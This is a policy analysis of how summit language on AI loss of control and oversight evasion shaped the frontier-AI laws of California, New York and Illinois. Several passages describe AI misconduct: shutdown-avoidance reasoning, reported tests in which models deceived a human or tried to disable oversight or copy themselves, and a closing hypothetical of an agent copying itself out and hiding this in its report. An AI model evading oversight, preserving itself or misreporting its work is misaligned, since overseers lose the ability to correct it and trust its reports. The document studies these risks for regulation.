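Legislators kept amending SB 1047 after the ministers published their statement, so the later changes are a rough test of Seoul's influence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed a revised version for a hearing on 18 June, four weeks after the statement. Its amendments limited the clause on autonomous conduct to serious or violent felonies and added mass casualties as an alternative to $500 million of damage. They also closed a loophole for harms that would be easy to cause without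 AI. The committee warned that the old wording might not have covered a robot that went on "a stabbing spree", because its creator could have used a knife instead.

The June version required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. One kind of incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. That resembles the ministers' concern about replication "without explicit human approval or permission", but the two phrases share no significant words, and the California clause isn't limited to replication. Lawmakers could have adopted the Seoul wording but didn't, and the committee's summary of the amended bill mentions neither evading human oversight nor autonomous replication.

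### What the committees cited instead

Neither committee mentioned Bletchley or Seoul in its analysis of SB 1047. Both drew mainly on American policy documents and open letters from AI researchers.

| Authority | What the committees used it for |
|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles (2017) | Human control over AI, and the possibility of catastrophic risk |
| White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | Protections for the public, such as access to a human alternative |
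| Federal risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency (2023) | A general account of AI risks |
| Future of Life Institute letter calling for a pause (2023) | The question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" |
| Center for AI Safety statement (2023) | The risk of human extinction |
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Evidence that companies had already accepted similar safeguards |
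| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | The computing threshold, and reports to government |
| CNAS report (March 2024) | The case for regulating before harm occurs |
| Definitions from the OECD, the EU AI Act and NIST | A definition of AI |
| "A Right to Warn" letter (June 2024) | "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems" |

Some of these authorities predate the summits. The Asilomar Principles came from a meeting of researchers and scholars in California, and the state's legislature formally endorsed them in 2018. In doing so, it supported keeping AI under human control five years before the governments met at Bletchley Park.

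The California Senate Judiciary Committee also had an obvious reason to cite the Bletchley Declaration but didn't. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had dismissed the threats the bill addressed as "imagined" and said they had "no basis in reality". The committee replied by quoting the Center for AI Safety's statement and supportive comments from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The declaration would have strengthened that reply, because in it 28 countries, including the United States, had warned of catastrophic harm.

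The bill's supporters had also read some of the same material as the people who worked on the Seoul text. The Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047, wrote to the Senate committee about scientists from the United States and China who had called for "red lines" on AI. They probably made that call at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, whose statement has the closest known match for the Seoul words on human approval. The letter also quoted a warning from METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, that new models might be able to "replicate autonomously". Supporters therefore knew about autonomous replication before the ministers adopted the term.

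The June analysis may allude to the summits in two places. It states that the bill's risk assessments "broadly align with national and international guidelines", but doesn't identify the guidelines. It also quotes the "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former employees of AI companies said that governments "across the world" had acknowledged the risks. Neither passage is specific enough to count as attribution. Other committees and floor analysts also reported on SB 1047, so these two documents can't show that nobody in the legislature mentioned the summits.

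### The control clauses of SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to recommend a policy on frontier AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published their final report in June 2025. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law that September.

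The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". In the codified text on the legal database CounselStack, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
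- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Two of the four kinds of incident directly concern control. The first is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The threshold of 50 people doesn't apply to this kind, so one injury is enough.

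The other involves a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception doesn't have to cause harm, but it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

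| SB 53 | Seoul ministerial statement | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | "evade human oversight" | "evasion of human control or oversight" |
| "loss of control of a frontier model" | No equivalent phrase | No equivalent in its lists of dangerous capabilities |
| "deceptive techniques" to "subvert the controls or monitoring" | "manipulation and deception" as a route to evading oversight | Evasion "through means of deception or obfuscation" |
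| "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | "safeguard circumvention" as a route to evading oversight | "evasion of human control or oversight" |
| "no meaningful human oversight" | "meaningful human oversight", in a passage on safeguards | No equivalent in its lists of dangerous capabilities |
| Exfiltration of a model's weights, causing death or injury | "autonomous replication and adaptation" | "self-replication or propagation" |
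| No equivalent in the control clauses | "capability or propensity" | No equivalent in its lists of dangerous capabilities |
| No equivalent in the control clauses | "without explicit human approval or permission" | No equivalent in its lists of dangerous capabilities |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Exfiltration usually means someone has stolen them, but the clause doesn't say who must do it. The clause might therefore cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside server, if someone died or was injured as a result. This is the closest SB 53's list of incidents comes to replication, and a drafter working from the Seoul sentence would probably have used that more direct term.

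### Where California found its words

SB 53 very likely took the phrase "circumventing oversight mechanisms" from the California experts' report. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the report's warning that capable systems may develop deceptive behaviour, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms designed to ensure their safety". Three ordinary words would be weak evidence by themselves, but they appear in both texts in discussions of the risks of models inside the companies that develop them, and the committee wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations".

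The report is also the reason legislators mentioned loss of control in the law's findings. The findings refer to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In an analysis published by the California Legislature, the bill author's office quoted the report's reference to "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", which the findings repeat almost word for word.

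The Assembly committee took the categories of malicious uses and malfunctions from the *International AI Safety Report*, though they resemble Bletchley's distinction between misuse and unintended problems. The committee also cited the report when it wrote that some models had shown "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight". That sentence is very close to the Seoul statement's wording, but it is in the committee's analysis and not in the law.

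The source of SB 53's phrase "evading the control" is harder to trace. The phrase is closer to the executive order than to the Seoul statement, because the order mentions evading both control and oversight, while the ministers mentioned only oversight. SB 53 also follows the order's sequence of weapons, cyberattacks and evasion, but it adds crimes committed without human supervision to the item on cyberattacks, which resembles SB 1047's clause on autonomous conduct. The drafters may therefore have combined the executive order and SB 1047.

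Lawmakers could also have taken the phrase from research. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, warned of models "evading human control" through deception. The executive order and the Seoul statement contain similar ideas, so a common source in AI safety research is more likely than copying from Seoul. The clause on deceiving developers is also more likely to come from that research. Neither summit text has anything like its exception for tests, which matters in practice because researchers often set up experiments to make models deceive them.

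"Meaningful human oversight" is the only phrase of any length that appears word for word in both SB 53 and the Seoul statement. The ministers wanted companies to be capable of such oversight as a safeguard. The California drafters used the absence of such oversight to decide when a cyberattack or crime counts towards catastrophic risk. The match is weak evidence of borrowing because all three words are common in AI policy and the purposes differ.

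The committee wrote that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report", the last being the California experts' report. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act contains the Bletchley sentence, but the committee discussed the Act in connection with which models to regulate. SB 53 also does not contain the recital's most distinctive phrase, "unintended issues of control".

Late amendments moved SB 53 further from the approach taken at Seoul, where ministers had worried about a model's capability or propensity to evade oversight even if it had not yet hurt anyone. Legislators merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". They also limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, so much of the bill's reporting duty now begins only after someone has died or been injured. The committee presented these changes as responses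 to opponents' concerns.

### How New York and Illinois took over the text

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The act's first version resembled California's vetoed SB 1047. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it required developers to report a model acting autonomously without a user's request, unauthorised use of a model, disclosure of its weights, and critical failures of control. SB 1047 had listed the same four kinds of event.

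Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amending bill is dated 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The bill replaced the Act's entire original text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the drafters replaced "critical harm" with California's term, "catastrophic risk". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports that California's text replaced much of New York's.

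New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same three kinds of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, including "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It also repeats California's clauses on loss of control, deception and circumventing oversight mechanisms. One of its findings uses California's phrase "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" but leaves out the examples that follow in SB 53, so that finding doesn't mention loss of control.

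New York's law kept a shorter deadline, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. That wording was in SB 1047 in June 2024, but California's legislature dropped it from the bill's successor.

Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the law as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York".

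The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* evidently draws on both California's and New York's laws. California requires a framework that "describes how" a developer "approaches" a list of tasks. New York changed this to "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. The Illinois act, in a version from before the signing, uses California's wording, but it also has New York's 72-hour deadline and its rule that a large developer must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state.

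Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators deleted that requirement before passing the bill.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Alternative threshold of property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
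| "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Yes | Identical | Identical |
| Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | Reportable | Identical | Identical |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Omitted from the final act | Yes |
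| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Summaries sometimes get the casualty threshold wrong. Even the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentioned "more than 50 deaths" in the introduction to its analysis, although the definition later in that analysis also counts serious injuries. An incident that killed ten people and seriously injured 45 would exceed the threshold in all three states. One that killed or seriously injured exactly 50 people would qualify only if it also caused enough property damage.

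New York's amended act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definitions of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois "virtually identical". The same clause on evading control appears in another Illinois bill, HB 4705, which also deals with child safety. California's text has become a template, so each state's use of it isn't separate evidence of the summits' influence. If California's drafters didn't take "evading the control" from Seoul, New York and Illinois didn't either, even though all three laws came after the Seoul statement.

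### What is known about the bills in Congress

Federal wording could eventually matter more than the states' because Congress can override state law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the state laws generally remain in place unless Congress passes a law displacing them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". According to Stix and colleagues, these include loss-of-control scenarios. The bill came after both summits, so its drafters could have borrowed the summits' wording.

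The term "loss of control" suggests another source, because neither summit's passage on control contains it. British officials used the phrase in other papers for the Bletchley summit, but it also appeared in the American letter of March 2023 that called for a pause and, by 2025, in the California experts' report. The senators could have found it in any of these places. It is unconfirmed whether they cited either summit when they presented the bill, and an explicit citation would be much better evidence than the phrase.

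Four later proposals, all from 2026, also need to be compared with the summit texts: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It is unconfirmed whether any of them repeats the summits' wording, or has a finding or sponsor's statement that cites the summits. Their subject alone doesn't show that they drew on the summits, since Congress had many other reasons to consider advanced AI by then.

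If a federal bill used the phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", that would suggest the wording came from California rather than from either summit. A general reference to losing control would be very weak evidence of any source.

### How closely each text is connected to the summits

The ratings below are based on dates, wording, any attribution and the drafting record. "Common source" means a text probably drew on the same research or earlier policy documents as the summit texts. "Unconnected" means only the subject or ordinary vocabulary links them, though a drafter's notes could still change that rating.

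| Text | Connection to the summit texts | Closest known source |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, clause on autonomous conduct | Unconnected; older than Seoul and unlike Bletchley | None established |
| SB 53, evading control and deceiving developers | Common source, probably | Executive Order 14110 and earlier research |
| SB 53, "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | Unconnected | Copied from the California experts' report |
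| SB 53, finding on loss of control | Unconnected | Copied from the California experts' report |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same as SB 53 for each shared clause | Copied from SB 53, with a reporting rule from SB 1047 |
| SB 315 | The same as SB 53 for each shared clause | Copied from SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Unconnected, judging by the term "loss of control" | None established |
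| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act and Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No rating; wording and citations unconfirmed | None established |

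## By what indirect routes did the summits reach lawmakers?

The summits probably influenced California's SB 53 indirectly, through a scientific report and a set of company promises. The governments at Bletchley agreed to support the *International AI Safety Report*. California's own expert report reused a phrase from it, and the law's findings took the phrase from there. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which SB 53 now requires from the largest developers. The evidence that the scientific report influenced the law is good. The link to the Seoul promises is plausible, but neither the bill's author nor the committee that analysed the bill named those promises.

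### What the scientists wrote about losing control

Yoshua Bengio and his team published an interim version of the report in time for the Seoul summit and the first full edition in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. The UN, the EU, the OECD and thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel. The 96 experts controlled the content and recommended no policies, so legislators could cite the report without seeming to adopt another government's position.

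The January edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario in which one or more AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path to regaining control".

The experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time couldn't cause a loss of control. They disagreed about how likely it was in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it severe enough to deserve attention. They also disagreed about the consequences. Some researchers feared human extinction, but Bengio also pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

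Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. The argument that they would, which British officials had also set out before Bletchley, is that a system can achieve most goals more reliably if nobody can interfere. For example, an AI system whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off.

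Some mathematical models extend this argument to most goals that a sufficiently capable system might learn in training. But some of the key models unrealistically assume that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training. Researchers also can't directly observe a system's "goals", and don't fully understand what it means for a system to have one.

A related worry is that a system might learn to behave well only when someone is watching. Bengio compares this to a dog that stays off the sofa only while its owner is at home. The experts thought sufficiently capable systems could in theory do this, but they had little evidence of how likely it was. They had even less research on gradual loss of control, in which no AI system resists its overseers, although British officials had described that possibility before Bletchley.

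The January edition also reported modest progress towards the capabilities that loss of control would probably require, including using computers autonomously, programming, gaining unauthorised access to digital systems and "identifying ways to evade human oversight". Ministers in Seoul had used the phrase "evade human oversight" eight months earlier, but it was already common among researchers.

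The second edition, published in February 2026, kept the condition that there be no clear path to regaining control. It named seven relevant capabilities, including oversight evasion, and reported laboratory tests of such behaviour. In January 2025 the experts had written that relevant studies of language models were only starting to appear. The second edition came too late to influence California's SB 53. Illinois passed its law later but copied the control clauses from SB 53.

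### How the report's words reached SB 53

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that any California law had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". The experts he then commissioned relied heavily on the international report, writing in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) that they "build directly upon" it in their account of AI's capabilities and risks.

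Some of the same people worked on both reports. Rishi Bommasani and Deborah Raji were in both writing groups, and Percy Liang and Dawn Song were senior advisers on both. Bengio reviewed a draft of the California report.

The clearest sign of the connection is a short list of risks for which evidence was growing:

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and society losing control over general-purpose AI" |
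| California report, June 2025 | "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" |
| Statement by SB 53's author, July 2025 | The same words, quoted from the California report |
| Findings of SB 53, July 2025 version | "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" |

The California experts credited this list of risks to the international report. Without that credit, the list would be weak evidence, because each risk is a common topic in AI safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, includes a statement in which the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, credits the California report. The finding's two categories of risk, malicious uses and malfunctions, also come from the international report.

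The enacted law still names all three risks, so a report that began at Bletchley supplied part of a California statute. But the words are in a finding, which explains why legislators acted and doesn't require developers to do anything.

The definition of loss of control became much broader along the way. Bommasani and colleagues described it as models operating "in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer", which omits the condition about regaining control. If an unsupervised AI agent deleted a customer's files overnight, the incident would fit the California description even if a technician could stop the agent and restore the files the next morning.

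The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the broader description in its second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September. It cited the international report for this passage, but the wording is almost entirely from the California report. The international report's definition is much stricter.

The committee cited the international report's chapter on loss of control for its claim about "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight", but its examples came from elsewhere. In one test, GPT-4 told a worker that it had impaired vision and so got help with a puzzle designed to block bots. In another, a model due to be replaced copied its own code onto the computer meant for its successor. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the risk, but did not mention that they broadly agreed existing systems couldn't yet cause a loss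 of control in the stricter sense.

The international report may have influenced SB 53's general approach more than its control clauses. Bengio had described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if policymakers wait for better evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Bommasani and colleagues responded by recommending policies that would produce evidence, such as publishing safety information and reporting incidents. SB 53 is built mainly around those two duties, and the committee quoted the dilemma in both its analyses.

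The California experts quoted the Bletchley Declaration directly only once, in a chapter about which companies a law should cover. The quoted passage, on "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, supported keeping regulation in proportion to the risk. They did not quote the Declaration's warning about control.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. They promised to assess the severe risks of their models and to set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

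Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next summit, in France. Companies could keep sensitive details out of the published version but would share more with trusted parties, including their home governments. They chose their own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking a promise.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt them. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. The timing suggests that the deadline set at Seoul was at least part of the reason.

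SB 53 made a similar document compulsory for the largest developers.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The company sets levels of intolerable risk | The company describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| If safeguards aren't good enough | The company won't develop or deploy the model | No ban, but the company describes how it reviews safeguards before deployment |
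| Outside experts | The company explains how they are involved, if at all | The company describes how it uses them to assess risks and safeguards |
| Information that isn't public | More detail for trusted parties, including home governments | Summaries of risks from internal use go to the state's emergency office |
| If a company breaks its own framework | No legal penalty | A civil penalty of up to $1 million |

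The penalty is the biggest change. Suppose a company's framework promises outside testing of any model that crosses a certain threshold, but the company skips the test to release such a model before its rival. It would risk only criticism under the Seoul commitments, but California's attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53.

But the law does not set a minimum standard for the frameworks, so a company can limit its obligations under them by promising little. It also leaves out the most demanding promise from Seoul, to stop if the risks were too high. SB 1047 would have gone further by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

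Company practice clearly influenced the bill. In early July 2025, the bill required developers to describe their testing but not their thresholds. The committee's staff had read in the California report that Google and OpenAI judged their models against thresholds, which the July analysis calls "ubiquitous" in the industry. Wiener agreed to require companies to disclose them. This doesn't show that the Seoul summit influenced the companies, since Google and OpenAI had both used thresholds before it.

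### Did Senator Wiener mean the Seoul commitments?

After the legislature passed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". The office did not specify which commitments, but named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that had promised to test their models and establish "robust safety and security protocols".

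All four companies had made the White House commitments of July 2023 as well as the Seoul ones. The promise to establish protocols matches the Seoul commitments more closely, because the White House had asked for tests and public reports on models but not for a company-wide framework. The July version of the bill's findings similarly stated that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to creating protocols and releasing the results of risk assessments.

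Wiener's office may not have been referring specifically to Seoul. "Safety and security protocols" was a term from SB 1047, and the committees that examined that bill had cited the White House commitments. The press release may refer to both sets of commitments, or to industry commitments in general. It is good evidence that Wiener wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law, but weak evidence that he got the idea from Seoul.

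The California report is a better link because it names the Frontier AI Safety Commitments several times. In it, Bommasani and colleagues advised the state to consider how new transparency rules would overlap with existing policies, and to harmonise them where appropriate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted most of a paragraph from the report to explain SB 53's framework requirement. The quotation stops shortly before a sentence that mentions the commitments, so whoever chose it very probably knew about them.

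### Would California have acted without the summits?

Legislators might have passed much the same law if neither summit had taken place. Wiener introduced SB 1047, which already dealt with shutting models down, before both the Seoul summit and the interim version of the international report.

The citations in the September 2025 analysis also support this view. The committee cited eight sources in its passage on loss of control, and only the international report came from a summit. The others were a book, a research paper, a magazine article, a technical explainer, an open letter, and documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about tests of their models.

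The wording of one duty in SB 53 may come from a company's test of its own model. The law requires large developers to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase from the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. The report uses the phrase shortly after quoting OpenAI's account of a test in which its o1 model was led to believe that people were monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal. The model tried to deactivate the "oversight mechanism" 5% of the time. The words that began in the international report appear in SB 53 only in a finding, which creates no duty.

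The summits' influence is hard to separate from that of open letters, however. In the September analysis, the committee cited the Center for AI Safety for its statement on the risk of extinction, but the sentence introducing the statement closely follows one in the international report, including the references to "several hundred" signatories and "pioneers" of the field. Still, a California committee had quoted the statement in 2024, before the full report existed, so legislators didn't need the report to find it.

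The fate of the two bills is a better argument for the summits' influence. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, whose supporters relied on open letters, and signed SB 53, which followed an expert report based partly on the work commissioned at Bletchley. But SB 53 was also much weaker. It did not require a shutdown capability or audits, its penalties were lower, and Anthropic publicly supported it. Those differences may have mattered more to the governor than the quality of the evidence.

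Without the international report, the California experts could have used other research. The California report also cites *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio and other prominent scientists published in *Science* in 2024. But that paper argues for a particular view, whereas the international report also recorded where experts disagreed, which Bommasani and colleagues considered important.

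Letters between Wiener's office and the California experts, or early drafts with comments, might show who first suggested the framework requirement, but not what legislators would have done without the summits. California would most likely have tried to regulate loss of control anyway, but with less international evidence to cite and fewer company frameworks to build on. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that the bill would "formalize practices" many developers already followed. That argument would have been harder to make if Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had not published frameworks seven months earlier.

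## Is the wording precise enough to apply as law?

The summit phrases would work badly as legal tests, and governments did not write them for that purpose. The later laws are more precise, but they lead to different results for the same event, as a hypothetical case shows.

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer uses an agent built on its most capable model to maintain its internal software. One night the agent copies itself to an outside server without approval. An engineer finds the copy the next morning and deletes it. The copy harmed no one. The developer is large, is subject to both California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most capable models, and has signed the EU's code of practice.

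### The copying under the summit texts

The copying is probably an "issue of control" under the Bletchley Declaration, because nobody wanted it and nobody could stop it during the night it went unnoticed. But the Declaration covers only issues "relating to alignment with human intent", so the cause matters. The copying fits that wording if the agent had learned in training that extra copies help it finish its work. If an engineer typed the wrong address into a backup instruction and the agent followed it, the failure has little to do with alignment.

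The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls the second kind of failure a "pure malfunction" and argues that such malfunctions could lead to a loss of control even if researchers solved alignment. The Declaration, read literally, does not cover them. Nobody has had to decide whether this omission was deliberate, because the answer has no consequences.

The AI Seoul Summit ministerial statement lists "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" as a way of evading human oversight. A lawyer could still object that an agent that made one copy of itself and stopped has replicated but not adapted. If the agent recorded the copying in a log, the lawyer could also object that it did not evade oversight, even if nobody read the log until morning. But the ministers' list is only illustrative, and the UK Government's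 press release gave replication as an example of evasion, so the statement very probably covers such an agent.

That doesn't make it a severe risk. The ministers were concerned with what a model can do or tends to do. The single copying event proves that the model can copy itself but is little evidence of how often it would. How severe the risk is depends on thresholds that governments planned to identify and still haven't agreed on.

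### The same night in the EU

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act also lists self-replication as a risk, whether or not the copying was approved. But the Act regulates systemic risks, and a copy that an engineer deletes the next morning has no significant impact on the EU market. The copying is still evidence about a systemic risk, and the developer must consider it when assessing the model.

The duty to report is much clearer. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The Code says these breaches include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which it defines as access to the weights or associated assets, or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. The duty applies even if no one is hurt, and the signatory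 can't argue that such a breach was too small to be serious, because the Code's glossary says "including" introduces the minimum that a term covers.

A developer has a better argument under the AI Act, which defines a serious incident by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so a developer could claim that copying without any of those harms isn't a serious incident. The drafters plainly meant otherwise, since they gave breaches a separate deadline, but a voluntary code can't change the Act's definition.

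If a firewall had stopped the copy, the episode would be a "near miss", which the Code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. The five-day deadline wouldn't apply, but the developer might still have to revise its report on the model's risks if the attempt seriously undermined its reasons for calling them acceptable, for example if it had assured regulators that the model would never try this.

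The Code's definition of exfiltration also leaves a gap. An agent consists of a model and the software around it. If the agent had started a second agent that used the same model over the internet, the weights would not have moved. Many people would say that the agent had copied itself, and the Seoul wording could cover this. The Code's definition would cover it only if the surrounding software counted as an "associated asset", a term the glossary doesn't explain.

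### Why California would not hear about it

The developer would probably have nothing to report in California. According to the statute's text on CounselStack, loss of control or exfiltration of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes "death or bodily injury". A third category requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The last category covers deception, and this agent has not deceived anyone so far.

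Suppose instead that the outside server belonged to a clinic, and the copy slowed it down so much that a patient received a drug too late and was injured. The developer would then have to report a loss of control, even though the agent behaved the same way in both versions. The server had a different owner, but the agent may not have known that.

The answer is the same in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* includes the same injury condition for exfiltration as California's law, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same injury condition for loss of control. If the condition isn't met, no duty arises, so Illinois's shorter deadline has no effect.

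Whether the copying points to a catastrophic risk is a separate question, because that term concerns harm that might happen. The definition covers a model's storage and use as well as its release, and it includes a model "evading the control" of its developer as one way such a risk can arise. It also requires a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the law's thresholds for casualties or property damage. The copying is weak evidence of such a risk if the copy could reach nothing important, but much stronger evidence if the model can carry out serious cyberattacks and the copy is running unsupervised with an internet connection.

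The statute also defines property to include intangible property. A lawyer might argue that the weights are worth more than the $1 billion threshold, so a leak alone could count as catastrophic. The wording allows this argument, although legislators evidently had disasters in mind rather than trade secrets, and a court might well reject it.

The state could still learn of the episode from the summaries of internal risks that large developers must send it. The California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* lets developers submit these summaries confidentially. The summaries might reveal a pattern of such events, but a developer could reasonably leave out a single harmless one. The owner of the server could also contact the state, since members of the public can report critical safety incidents, but the same definition of an incident would apply.

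### When the agent misleads its developer

Suppose the agent's morning report describes a night of routine maintenance and doesn't mention the copy, and an engineer finds out a week later. Only the deception clause in California's definition could make this reportable without any harm, and each of the clause's conditions raises a question.

California's clause applies only if the agent uses "deceptive techniques" against the developer, and California doesn't define that phrase. The EU Code defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs, including behaviour aimed at evading oversight. A single misleading report might not meet that definition. California's clause also wouldn't apply if the agent had misled only a customer, such as another company using it.

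The deception must also serve "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. A false report that hides an unauthorised copy probably meets this condition, because developers rely on such reports to monitor their agents. This would be harder to show if the agent habitually wrote short, careless summaries that left out half of what it did.

Deception in a test doesn't count if the test was "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception wouldn't apply if the agent lied unprompted while the developer was testing its programming, because that test wasn't designed to elicit lying. It is less clear whether the exception applies if a test of deception goes wrong and a copy of the agent reaches a real outside server, since the test was designed to elicit the lie but not the copying.

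The hardest condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't specify what the increase is measured against. A developer that had already published a pessimistic assessment of its model could argue that the deception revealed nothing new, which would be much harder to argue if it had described the same model as safe. The more cautious company could therefore have the weaker duty to report, which can't be what legislators wanted.

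A sensible regulator would look at what the agent could have done while nobody knew about the copy. There is a good case for reporting if a highly capable model had a week on the open internet, but almost none if a weak agent was on an isolated server. However, the developer makes the first judgement, and it has a strong incentive to describe the incident as the less serious kind.

| Text | The agent copies itself and harms no one | It also misleads its developer | What the developer must do |
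|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Probably an issue of control | More clearly one, because of the link to alignment | Nothing |
| Seoul ministerial statement | A named behaviour | Two named behaviours | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and recital 110 | Evidence of a systemic risk | Stronger evidence | Assess and reduce the risk |
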